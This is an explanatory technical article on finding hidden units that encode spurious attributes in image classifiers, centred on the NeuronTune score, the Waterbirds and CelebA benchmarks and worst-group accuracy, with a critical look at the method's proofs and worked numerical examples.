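# Finding the Neurons That Respond to Spurious Attributes in a Trained Classifier

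## Spurious attributes, groups and hidden units

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs rather than from written descriptions of each class. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers mostly match the labels. The network can therefore come to rely on anything in the photographs that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to what the class means. Waterbirds spend much of their time near water, so a network can score well by recognising water. In a medical example, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recount how a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital, because pneumonia was more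 common at some hospitals than at others.

If a network uses a cue like this, the cue must affect the outputs of its hidden units, which are the numbers the network computes between picture and answer. Several methods try to find the units that carry the unwanted cue. The main one here is *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), which compares a unit's values on pictures the network classifies correctly with its values on pictures it gets wrong.

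### Inside the classifier

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, is a typical example. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into 2,048 small grids of numbers, each showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. The network then averages each grid to a single number, a step called pooling, which produces a list of 2,048 numbers. Everything up to this point is the feature extractor. Each position in the list is a unit (also called a neuron, dimension or neural feature), and the number a picture produces there is the unit's activation. In ResNet-50 these pooled activations are never negative.

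The last layer is the linear head. It computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the activations, and the class with the highest score is the prediction:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{i=1}^{2048} w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. With two classes, the head has only 4,096 weights, two for each unit.

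The score is a sum with one term per unit, and the term $w_{c,i}\,a_i$ is unit $i$'s contribution to class $c$. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.5 on some picture, a weight of 0.4 towards "waterbird" and a weight of −0.2 towards "landbird". It adds 0.6 to the first score and subtracts 0.3 from the second, so it moves the comparison by 0.9 in favour of "waterbird". *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used an averaged version of this product to choose which units people would inspect. For each class, it averaged each unit's activation over all the images that the network assigned to that class, multiplied the mean by the weight, and kept the five highest-ranking units out of 2,048. A unit may fire strongly on every picture of a lake and still have little or no effect on the answer if its weights are close to zero or equal for both classes.

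The split into extractor and head is also why so much of this research concentrates on the last layer. Delzer and Bender describe a popular repair method that assumes the extractor learns the bird's shape well even from skewed data, and that the head gives the background too much weight. If that is right, one can find the units that respond to the background and change how the head uses them, without retraining the whole network.

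### Core and spurious attributes

Singla and Feizi call an attribute core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it is likely to appear alongside the object without being part of it, like fingers in pictures of band-aids. Zheng and colleagues make the distinction causal, so feathers are core because they help to make something a waterbird, while a watery background is spurious because it does not. The two definitions agree for birds, but the first is awkward for faces because a person's gender is not a separate object next to their hair.

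*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), gives a more general definition. It starts with a task and a decision about which input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between another feature and the target is then spurious, even a perfect one. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others arise from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature.

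On this definition, spuriousness is a relation between an attribute and a task, so the same attribute can be spurious for one task and relevant to another. The survey gives the example of bird pictures. If the task were to sort them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. Researchers have changed the task in this way with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, instead made smiling the label and treated blond hair as spurious. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, also trained a smile detector on CelebA, and asked whether its answer would change if the same person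 had longer hair, which should not matter.

So a unit that responds to blond hair carries a core attribute in one of these networks and a spurious one in the other. Examining the unit alone cannot show which it is. Delzer and Bender point out that even within a single task, a feature that misleads the network about one class may be a valid clue to another. This is a problem for any method that removes the feature for all classes.

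An attribute can be spurious by definition yet do little harm. Steinmann and colleagues use "shortcut" only when the model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. In the smiling task, Truong and Truong's networks did almost as well on their worst combination of smile and hair colour as they did overall, which suggests that hair colour was hardly a shortcut.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the examples in this field come from two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf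 forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. The same team introduced the CelebA hair-colour task in the form that later work uses, and *HSFM* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark.

A group is the set of all examples that share both a class and a value of the spurious attribute. Two classes and two attribute values give four groups, and Zheng and colleagues list the group sizes as follows.

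| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,874 |
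| CelebA | blond | male | 1,387 | 182 |

Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land, and 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training images show a blond man. Classifiers have the most trouble with these minority groups, each of which makes up about 1% of its training set.

Waterbirds and CelebA differ in how well the spurious attribute predicts the class. In Waterbirds, each background predicts one class. A rule that used the background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on every image in the two minority groups. In CelebA, gender is a reliable predictor only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, but only 24% of the women are blond, so predicting "blond" for every woman would be wrong most of the time. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes networks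 as learning to use maleness as evidence for "not blond". *HSFM* also includes a smaller version of CelebA in which gender predicts both classes, with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women.

The validation sets differ too. A validation set is a portion of labelled data held back from training, normally for choosing between versions of a model. In Waterbirds, it splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, 467 to 466 for landbirds and 133 to 133 for waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way to measure accuracy on the rare groups, and they could do so only because they constructed the images themselves. They warn that a typical project would get its validation set by randomly dividing the available data. A random sample of the same size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133.

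CelebA's validation set is much closer to that ordinary situation. It has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women, so men make up 6% of the blond images, almost the same share as in training. By default, Zheng and colleagues use the validation set as their identification data, the labelled examples on which they score the units. On Waterbirds, they therefore score units on images in which bird and background are not correlated, an advantage that a user with ordinary data would not have. Delzer and Bender similarly criticize earlier evaluations of repair methods, many of which relied on validation sets with plenty of minority examples.

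### Worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_j), y_j\big)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the network's output for image $x_j$, $y_j$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ measures how bad the output is. Every image has weight $1/n$, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for about 1.2% of the terms in the sum, and doing badly on them raises the loss very little. A large network can also memorise these 56 images, which brings their training loss to zero without helping the network classify new images of waterbirds on land.

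Average accuracy hides the problem for the same reason, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

Suppose a network tested on the Waterbirds validation set correctly classifies 458 of the 467 landbirds on land (98.1%), 420 of the 466 landbirds on water (90.1%), 126 of the 133 waterbirds on water (94.7%) and 80 of the 133 waterbirds on land (60.2%). With these made-up results, its worst-group accuracy is 60.2% and its overall accuracy is 90.4% (1,084 of 1,199 images).

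The even split gives the rare groups far more weight than they have in training, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set when they compute average test accuracy. With this weighting, the invented network's average rises to 96.6%, and its worst-group accuracy stays at 60.2%. These numbers are close to those of the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

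Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on the group with the worst result, which is often small. A measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about four percentage points with 133 images and about 13 points with 14 images.

### A model's errors in place of group labels

Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so somebody has to record the spurious attribute as well as the class for every image. This is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of detecting toxic comments online, where an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Somebody must also have guessed the attribute beforehand. Delzer and Bender tried an automatic substitute, Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters pictures of what the network responded to in each image, and found that it struggled with complex features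 and very small minority groups. Zheng and colleagues also object that group labels describe the data and may not match the bias that a given network has picked up.

The network's mistakes can help identify minority examples with less labeling. If the network relies on the background, it will tend to fail where the background is misleading, so its errors should contain a disproportionate share of minority examples. Liu and colleagues use this idea by training a first network briefly, then training a second with more weight on the training images that the first misclassified. They still needed group labels on a small validation set to tune the procedure. Zheng and colleagues use no group labels and examine how the units respond to the misclassified images.

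The invented network misclassifies 60 of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, and 53 of those 60 are on land. Of the 206 it classifies correctly, only 80 are on land. Comparing misclassified with correctly classified waterbirds can therefore roughly substitute for comparing waterbirds on land with those on water, and the only labels it requires are class labels.

How closely the errors match the minority group depends on the mix of groups. With the same accuracies but the training set's proportions (1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land), the network would make about 78 errors, only 22 of them on land. Waterbirds on land would still be heavily over-represented, at 29% of the errors against 5% of the waterbirds, but most of the errors would be waterbirds on water that the network missed for some other reason. For a score built on medians, like the one in *NeuronTune*, it matters whether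 the minority group supplies most of the errors or less than a third of them.

A method that relies on errors also needs the network to make some. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, leaving almost no errors to compare. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping the first network's training early, and Zheng and colleagues by using images that the network did not train on. Neither solution helps if the data contain no misleading cases. Singla and Feizi objected to earlier methods that searched for spurious features among a network's failures because a network may use a spurious feature to classify every available image correctly, leaving no errors that would reveal it. They therefore chose their units by contribution, without looking at errors.

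## Scoring a unit by its activations on correct and incorrect predictions

Zheng and colleagues score each unit separately for each class by comparing its activations on misclassified and correctly classified images. A high score for waterbirds suggests that the unit responds to something that misleads the network, such as a forest behind the bird.

### The procedure

1. Run every image in the identification data through the network. Record the activation of each unit and whether the prediction was right.
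2. Take the images of one class and split them into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified.
3. For each unit, find the median activation in each part, and subtract the median for the correct images from the median for the misclassified ones.
4. Flag the unit if the difference exceeds a threshold.
5. Do the same for every other class, and merge the flagged units into a single list.

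The difference in step 3 is the spuriousness score. For unit $i$ and class $y$,

$$\delta_i^y = \text{Med}(\text{activations on misclassified images}) - \text{Med}(\text{activations on correct images})$$

and the final list contains every unit with $\delta_i^y > \lambda$ for at least one class. The threshold $\lambda$ is zero by default. In the theory behind the score, each activation is a simple weighted sum of a core and a spurious part, and zero is then the natural dividing line. Zheng and colleagues added an adjustable threshold because real networks mix the two parts in more complicated ways, but they report that zero works well in practice.

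They interpret a positive score as a sign that the unit contributes to mistakes on the class and little to correct predictions. A negative score means that the network tends to classify correctly when the unit is active and incorrectly when it is not, as one would expect if the unit responded to a core attribute. They do not claim that a flagged unit responds only to spurious attributes, since most units respond to a mixture.

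Merging the classes matters because each background causes errors on only one of the two birds. A unit that responds to water is active on most correctly classified waterbirds, so its score for that class is negative. Its score for landbirds is positive because the landbirds that the network misclassifies are often on water. Zheng and colleagues examined the three highest-scoring units for each class and found that those for landbirds responded mainly to water backgrounds and those for waterbirds mainly to land.

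The method suppresses every unit on the merged list for all classes. This seems to conflict with Delzer and Bender's point that a misleading feature for one class may be a valid clue to another. Zheng and colleagues reply with the example of a unit that responds to the colour blue, which would be spurious for a class called "rectangle" and core for a class called "blue". A blue rectangle would belong to both classes, so they regard the task itself as badly defined. Their reply covers attributes that objects of two classes can fully share, but not a core attribute that is strong in one class and faintly present in the other, a case that causes problems discussed below.

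After flagging, the method sets the flagged activations to zero and retrains the linear head, using batches with equal numbers of images from each class. It alternates between scoring and retraining. The feature extractor stays fixed, so an image's activations never change, but retraining can change which images the head gets wrong and therefore which activations go into each median. If the head makes no mistakes on a class, that class has no score.

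### Twelve waterbirds

The following numbers are invented. A network classifies seven of twelve waterbird photographs correctly and misclassifies the other five as landbirds. Of three units in the network, one responds to land backgrounds, one to the shape of a waterbird, and one to nothing in particular.

| Image | Background | Prediction | Land unit | Shape unit | Noise unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
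| 1 | water | correct | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | water | correct | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | water | correct | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | water | correct | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | water | correct | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | water | correct | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | land | correct | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | land | wrong | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 9 | land | wrong | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | land | wrong | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
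| 11 | land | wrong | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 12 | water | wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the seven correctly classified images, the land unit's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.6, with a median of 0.3. On the five misclassified images, they are 0.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7, with a median of 1.4. The unit's score is the difference between the medians, 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The same calculation gives the scores for the other two units.

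| Unit | Median, misclassified | Median, correct | Score | Flagged at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | yes |
| Shape | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 | no |
| Noise | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |

Suppose we draw two histograms of each unit's activations, one for correctly classified images and one for misclassified images. For the land unit, activations cluster near zero on the correct images and between 1.2 and 1.7 on the misclassified ones. Each histogram has one outlier. The outlier among the correct images is image 7, a bird on land whose shape was clear enough for the network to get it right, and the other is image 12, a bird on water that the network misclassified, perhaps because the bird was partly hidden.

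The shape unit has the opposite pattern, with the correct images further to the right. Its histograms overlap a little, between 1.1 and 1.2. The noise unit's histograms cover the same range and hardly differ. Its score of 0.1 is due to chance in which images were misclassified, but a threshold of zero still flags it. A threshold of 0.2 would not have flagged it.

### Medians and means

Zheng and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme activations barely affect it. In the example, suppose image 12 showed a whole flock and gave the shape unit an activation of 9.0 instead of 0.4. The mean over the misclassified images would rise from 0.8 to about 2.5. The mean over the correct ones is about 1.5, so a score based on means would flag the shape unit. The median over the misclassified images would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9, so the score would still be negative, at −0.6.

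This robustness also has a drawback, because a large part of the data can show a pattern we want to detect without affecting the median. Suppose images 10 and 11 had shown birds on water, with a land activation of 0.3 each. Two of the five mistakes would still involve a land background, a far larger proportion than the share of waterbirds on land. But the median over the misclassified images would be 0.3, the same as for the correct images, and the land unit's score would fall to zero. With means, the difference would still be about 0.36. The proof behind the score assumes that the minority group makes up more than half of the errors.

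### A synthetic test with three dimensions

Zheng and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data, where they knew what each unit stood for. Each example consists of three numbers, treated as the output of a feature extractor, and has a label $y$ of −1 or +1. The first number is the core dimension, which equals the label plus random noise with a variance of 0.6. The second is the spurious dimension, which in the training data is centred on 0 for 95% of the examples with label −1 and on 1 for the remaining 5%, with the proportions reversed for label +1. Its noise has a variance of only 0.1, so it is much less noisy than the core dimension. The third number is pure noise.

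They trained a logistic regression on these data, which amounts to a linear head for two classes. It classified 95.4% of the training examples correctly but only 66.2% of the worst group. In the test data, they cut each class's majority group from 95% to 10%, so that a model relying on the second dimension would do badly, as this one did. The procedure flagged the second dimension. When they retrained the model with the second and third dimensions suppressed, worst-group accuracy on the test data rose significantly.

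The settings are simple enough to calculate what the histograms should look like. Suppose the model ignores the noise dimension, treats the two classes symmetrically, and predicts +1 whenever

$$v^c + 1.27\,(v^s - 0.5) > 0$$

where $v^c$ is the core value and $v^s$ the spurious value. This rule yields an average accuracy of 95.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.2%, the same as the reported figures, so it is probably close to the model that Zheng and colleagues trained.

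For examples with label −1, the core values of the correctly classified examples form a single hump around −1. Those of the misclassified examples form a hump further to the right, with a median of about 0.3, because noise pushed them towards the other class. On the spurious dimension, the correctly classified examples cluster around 0, with a small bump near 1 from minority examples. The misclassified examples form two overlapping humps, one around 0.3 and the other a little above 1, with an overall median of about 0.55.

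The hump around 0.3 comes from the majority group, which supplies most of the errors. Minority examples make up 5% of the training data, and the model misclassifies at most 33.8% of them, so they account for no more than 1.7 of the 4.6 percentage points of error. The median still picks out the spurious dimension, unlike in the altered bird example, because the misclassified majority examples also tend to have unusually high spurious values, which helped push them over the boundary. The score can therefore work with fewer minority errors than the proof assumes, if the spurious value varies within the majority group and the model is sensitive to that variation.

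### Absolute values and the position of zero

If applied to the raw values in this experiment, the procedure would wrongly flag the core dimension, the only one that defines the classes. For label −1, the core dimension's median is about −1.04 on correctly classified examples and 0.30 on misclassified ones. The difference between them gives a score of 1.34, more than twice the score of the spurious dimension.

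This happens because low values of the core attribute indicate label −1. The classifier gets an example with that label wrong when its core value is too high, and a unit counts as spurious when its values are higher among the errors. The same dimension scores −1.34 for label +1, but because the classes are merged, one positive score is enough to mark it as spurious.

In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues replaced each activation with its absolute value before scoring, so that a large number indicates a strong contribution to the prediction in either direction. With absolute values, −1 counts as strong evidence and 0.3 as weak, and the core dimension passes. The table gives the calculated medians for label −1.

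| Dimension | Values | Median, correct | Median, misclassified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | raw | −1.04 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| Core | absolute | 1.04 | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| Spurious | raw | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Spurious | absolute | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Absolute values give the right answer here because of where zero lies on each dimension. The core values of the two classes are equally far from zero on opposite sides, while the spurious values are zero or greater. The position of zero has no bearing on how the classifier behaves, because adding a constant $k$ to a unit's activation on every image changes no prediction if $w_{c,i}\,k$ is subtracted from the constant $b_c$ in each class score.

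Adding 3 to the core dimension in this way makes nearly all its values positive, centred on 2 for one class and 4 for the other, so taking absolute values changes almost nothing. For label −1 the score is 1.34 again, and the procedure flags the core dimension. Subtracting 0.5 from the spurious dimension instead moves its two centres to −0.5 and 0.5. Correct examples then have a median absolute value of about 0.5, and misclassified ones about 0.35, because they fall closer to zero. The score is about −0.15 for both classes, so the procedure misses the spurious dimension. Both altered classifiers make the same predictions as the original and rely on the spurious attribute to the same extent.

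Zero is more meaningful in the activations of a ResNet-50. The network's last step before pooling is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a pooled activation of zero means that the unit's pattern appears nowhere in the image. Taking absolute values doesn't change these activations, and it doesn't protect a core attribute that one of the classes lacks.

Suppose the shape unit from the bird example has a median activation of 0.2 on correctly classified landbirds and 0.5 on landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, because some of the misclassified birds look a little like ducks. Its score for landbirds is 0.3, so the procedure flags the unit and suppresses it for both classes, although its score for waterbirds was −0.7.

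Some of this is unavoidable with two classes. Let $\Delta w_i$ be the unit's weight towards "waterbird" minus its weight towards "landbird". For every misclassified landbird, the waterbird score is higher than the landbird score, and for every correctly classified landbird it is lower. Averaging over the two sets of landbirds and subtracting gives

$$\sum_i \Delta w_i\,\big(\bar a_i^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{cor}}\big) > 0$$

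where $\bar a_i^{\,\text{mis}}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,\text{cor}}$ are the unit's mean activations on misclassified and correctly classified landbirds. On balance, then, units that favour "waterbird" must be more active on the misclassified landbirds, whether they respond to lakes or to webbed feet. The inequality is exact for means and only a rough guide for medians, and it concerns the weighted total, so individual units can go the other way. Still, a positive score for landbirds is partly just a sign that a unit favours "waterbird". Zheng and colleagues describe the pattern in similar terms when they write that flagged dimensions have high activations for "undesired classes".

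A background unit therefore differs from a shape unit more in the size of its score than in its sign. Landbirds on water activate a water unit fully, whereas few landbirds look enough like a duck to strongly activate a unit that responds to duck shapes. The three top-scoring units for landbirds in Waterbirds responded mainly to water, which fits this account. However, a threshold of zero treats small and large positive scores the same.

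Absolute values matter when a network's activations can be negative. Zheng and colleagues used BERT, a language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, for their two text datasets. *Scalable Neural Network Kernels* (2023) describes how models of this kind commonly pass that list through a layer ending in a tanh function before classification. Tanh produces values between −1 and 1. A unit near −1 may then be as informative as one near 1, but the raw score would treat them differently.

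Taking absolute values also discards an activation's sign, which can matter more than its magnitude. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, combined the activations of pairs of images from different classes, taking the magnitudes from one image and the signs from the other. In 91% of swaps at the last block of ViT-B/16, an image classifier that is a transformer like BERT, the prediction followed the image that supplied the signs. Replacing each image's magnitudes with the batch average while keeping its signs left accuracy above 90%.

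In ResNet-50, the same swap had no effect after the ReLU, where all signs are positive, but replacing the magnitudes there reduced accuracy almost to chance. Yıldırım changed all the units at once, so the experiment does not show what any single unit contributes. It suggests that a score computed on absolute values would discard most of the class information in a network like ViT-B/16. Zheng and colleagues used ResNets and BERT, so they did not test that case.

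### Choosing a model with SFit

Retraining produces a series of heads, and without group labels, a poor choice among them can undo much of a method's benefit. On CelebA, *Just Train Twice* reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% with group labels for model selection, but 52.3% when Zheng and colleagues selected its model by worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any class).

For their own method they propose the spuriousness fitness score, or SFit, which adds up the sizes of all the spuriousness scores:

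$$\text{SFit} = \sum_i \sum_y \big|\delta_i^y\big|$$

For the twelve waterbirds, SFit would be 1.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.9. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, the sum has 4,096 terms. Zheng and colleagues choose the head with the highest SFit. They reason that a high SFit means flagged and unflagged units are easy to tell apart, and a low one suggests a model that memorises examples. They support the choice with experiments but give no derivation.

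A high SFit may not always indicate a robust model. SFit treats positive and negative scores alike, so a large gap on a background unit raises it as much as a large gap on a core unit. In the bird example, the land unit contributes more than half of the total because the network fails on birds with land behind them. A head that makes very few mistakes can also have a high SFit by chance, since a median over a handful of images can vary widely. And because SFit adds the sizes of the scores without rescaling them, units with a wider range of activations count for more.

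Zheng and colleagues also ran *NeuronTune* with worst-class accuracy as the selection rule, which shows how much SFit adds. The figures are worst-group accuracies on the test set, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| SFit | 92.2% ± 0.3 | 83.1% ± 1.1 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 91.8% ± 0.8 | 83.0% ± 2.8 |

The averages differ by less than half a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. SFit's results were steadier on both datasets, but *NeuronTune* did about as well on average with a simpler rule that also needs no group labels.

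## Why the score should work, and what the proof assumes

Zheng and colleagues support the score with a theory about a small linear network. Its main result, a formula for one unit's score on one class, holds up reasonably well. They also claim that suppressing the flagged units must bring the network closer to an unbiased one, but this does not follow from their proof.

### The linear model

Each example in the theory has a label $y$, a core part $x_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious part $x_{\text{spu}}$. Both parts are lists of numbers, and they relate to the label as follows:

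$$y = \beta^T x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = (2a-1)\,\gamma\, y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The label is the core signal $\beta^T x_{\text{core}}$, a weighted sum of the core numbers, plus some noise. The spurious part is the label times $2a-1$ along a fixed direction $\gamma$, also with noise. The variable $a$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the factor $2a-1$ is either +1, which keeps the label's sign, or −1, which flips it. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have length one, and the two noise terms have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$.

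In Waterbirds, positive labels stand for waterbirds and $\gamma$ points towards water. The sign is +1 for a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and −1 for the two minority groups. Setting $p = 0.95$ matches the training set. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the core noise is much larger than the spurious noise, so that the background is the less noisy predictor of the label during training. They adapted the model from *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), which studied the case $p = 1$, where the background always agrees with the label in training.

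The network has two linear layers. The first computes the activations, like a feature extractor, and the second is the head:

$$f(x) = \sum_i b_i e_i, \qquad e_i = w_{\text{core},i}^T x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu},i}^T x_{\text{spu}}$$

Two numbers summarise what unit $i$ responds to. Its core response is $c_i = \beta^T w_{\text{core},i}$, and its spurious response is $g_i = \gamma^T w_{\text{spu},i}$. A water detector has a positive $g_i$ and a land detector a negative one. The network's core weight is the sum of $b_i c_i$ over all units, and its spurious weight is the sum of $b_i g_i$. An unbiased network has a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.

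Training minimises the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$. According to Lemma 1 in the paper, this produces a core weight of $1 - z^*$ and a spurious weight of

$$z^* = (2p-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the variance of the core noise divided by the sum of the two noise variances. If $p$ is close to 1 and the core noise dominates, $z^*$ is close to 1, and the network relies almost entirely on the background.

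### The formula for one class

For classification, the labels are $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and the sign of $f(x)$ is the prediction. The number $\mu$ is the average core signal in the positive class. Inserting the definition of $x_{\text{spu}}$ into the activation of unit $i$ gives, for a waterbird,

$$e_i = w_{\text{core},i}^T x_{\text{core}} + (2a-1)\,\mu g_i + \text{noise}$$

Let $m_i$ be the average of the first term. The unit's average activation is then $m_i + \mu g_i$ for waterbirds on water and $m_i - \mu g_i$ for waterbirds on land.

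The next step carries most of the argument. Suppose that most correct predictions come from examples where the correlation holds, and most errors from examples where it breaks. The median over the correct waterbirds is then roughly the typical value on water, and the median over the misclassified ones roughly the typical value on land. Subtracting the first from the second gives Theorem 4.2:

$$\delta_i \approx (m_i - \mu g_i) - (m_i + \mu g_i) = -2\mu g_i$$

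The core term cancels, leaving only the spurious response. A land detector with $g_i = -1$ scores $2\mu$ on waterbirds, so the procedure flags it. A unit that responds only to the bird scores zero.

### Whether the errors come from the minority

Lemma 2 is meant to show that most of the network's errors are on the minority group. It requires $p > 3/4$, core noise much larger than spurious noise, and almost no errors on the majority group. The first two conditions make $z^*$ greater than one half. The typical output for a waterbird on land, $(1-2z^*)\mu$, is then negative, so the network misclassifies most of these birds. Under the third condition, it classifies nearly every waterbird on water correctly, so most of the errors are on the minority group.

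Zheng and colleagues justify the third condition by arguing that the outputs vary little when $z^*$ approaches zero, but their other two conditions keep $z^*$ above one half. They also overestimate how much the outputs vary, because they let the core signal and the core noise vary independently even though the two must add up to $\mu$ for a fixed label.

The difference is large when $p = 0.95$, $\mu = 1$ and the noise variances are those of the paper's synthetic experiment, 0.6 for the core signal and 0.1 for the spurious one. By the paper's formula, the minority supplies at most 41% of the errors, too few for the lemma's conclusion to hold. If we instead set the core signal equal to the label plus noise and fit the network by least squares, it misclassifies 81% of the minority and 0.2% of the majority. The minority then accounts for 96% of the errors, so the lemma's conclusion can be right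 even though its proof is faulty.

The minority does not always supply most of the errors. In the synthetic experiment, it supplied well under half. The noise was the same, but the two spurious values were 0 and 1, half as far apart as −1 and 1, so many more majority examples were misclassified.

Experiments on real networks provide some evidence for this step. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) ranked held-out images within each class by their loss, which is high when a network is confidently wrong. On Waterbirds and CelebA, minority images were more common among the high-loss images, and their share grew as the selection narrowed to the highest losses. However, a network can still classify a high-loss image correctly, and the share of minority images can grow without exceeding one half.

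Mislabelled examples weaken the link. Ye and colleagues flipped some of the Waterbirds labels and compared several training methods, retraining the last layer after each. With 10% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6% after ordinary training, but from 93.3% to 78.6% after *Just Train Twice*, which gives more weight to misclassified examples. They suggest that label noise caused many of those misclassifications.

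Even when the minority group makes up more than half of the errors, the median activation over the errors may not be near the centre of that group's activations. Suppose 60% of the errors are on land and 40% on water, and a water detector's activations on the two backgrounds do not overlap. The median then falls among the land activations, but only a sixth of them lie between it and the water activations. Its distance from the centre of the land activations depends on how widely they vary.

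The proof also assumes that the core term has the same average among correctly classified and misclassified examples. But misclassified birds tend to have weak core signals, which is partly why the network misclassified them. In the synthetic experiment, the formula predicts a score of zero for the core dimension, but the calculated raw scores were −1.34 for one label and 1.34 for the other.

### The other class, and absolute values

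The score's sign should depend on the label, but Theorem 4.2 gives the same formula for both labels, and Zheng and colleagues prove Lemma 2 only for the positive label, "without loss of generality". For a landbird the label is $-\mu$, so a unit's average activation is $-\mu g_i$ plus its core term when the correlation holds, and $+\mu g_i$ plus the same term when it breaks. The landbird score is therefore $+2\mu g_i$.

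This makes sense for background detectors, but the full procedure merges the flagged units from both classes. The waterbird score flags a unit if $g_i$ is negative, and the landbird score flags it if $g_i$ is positive. With a threshold of zero, the procedure therefore flags every unit except those with no spurious response, and a trained network is unlikely to have many of those.

In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues took absolute values before scoring, which changes the result again. Suppose the noise is small and the unit's core term averages $\mu c_i$ for waterbirds and $-\mu c_i$ for landbirds. The score is then the same for both classes:

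$$\delta_i \approx \mu\big(|c_i - g_i| - |c_i + g_i|\big)$$

This is positive exactly when $c_i$ and $g_i$ have opposite signs. The table gives the scores of five simple units for $\mu = 1$.

| Unit responds to | $c_i$ | $g_i$ | Raw score, waterbirds | Raw score, landbirds | Absolute score, either class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Land | 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Waterbird shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
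| Waterbird shape and water | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Waterbird shape and land | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

With absolute values, pure background detectors, the units most worth finding, score zero, the same as a pure shape detector. The only flagged unit is the last, which combines a bird shape with the background that usually goes with the other class.

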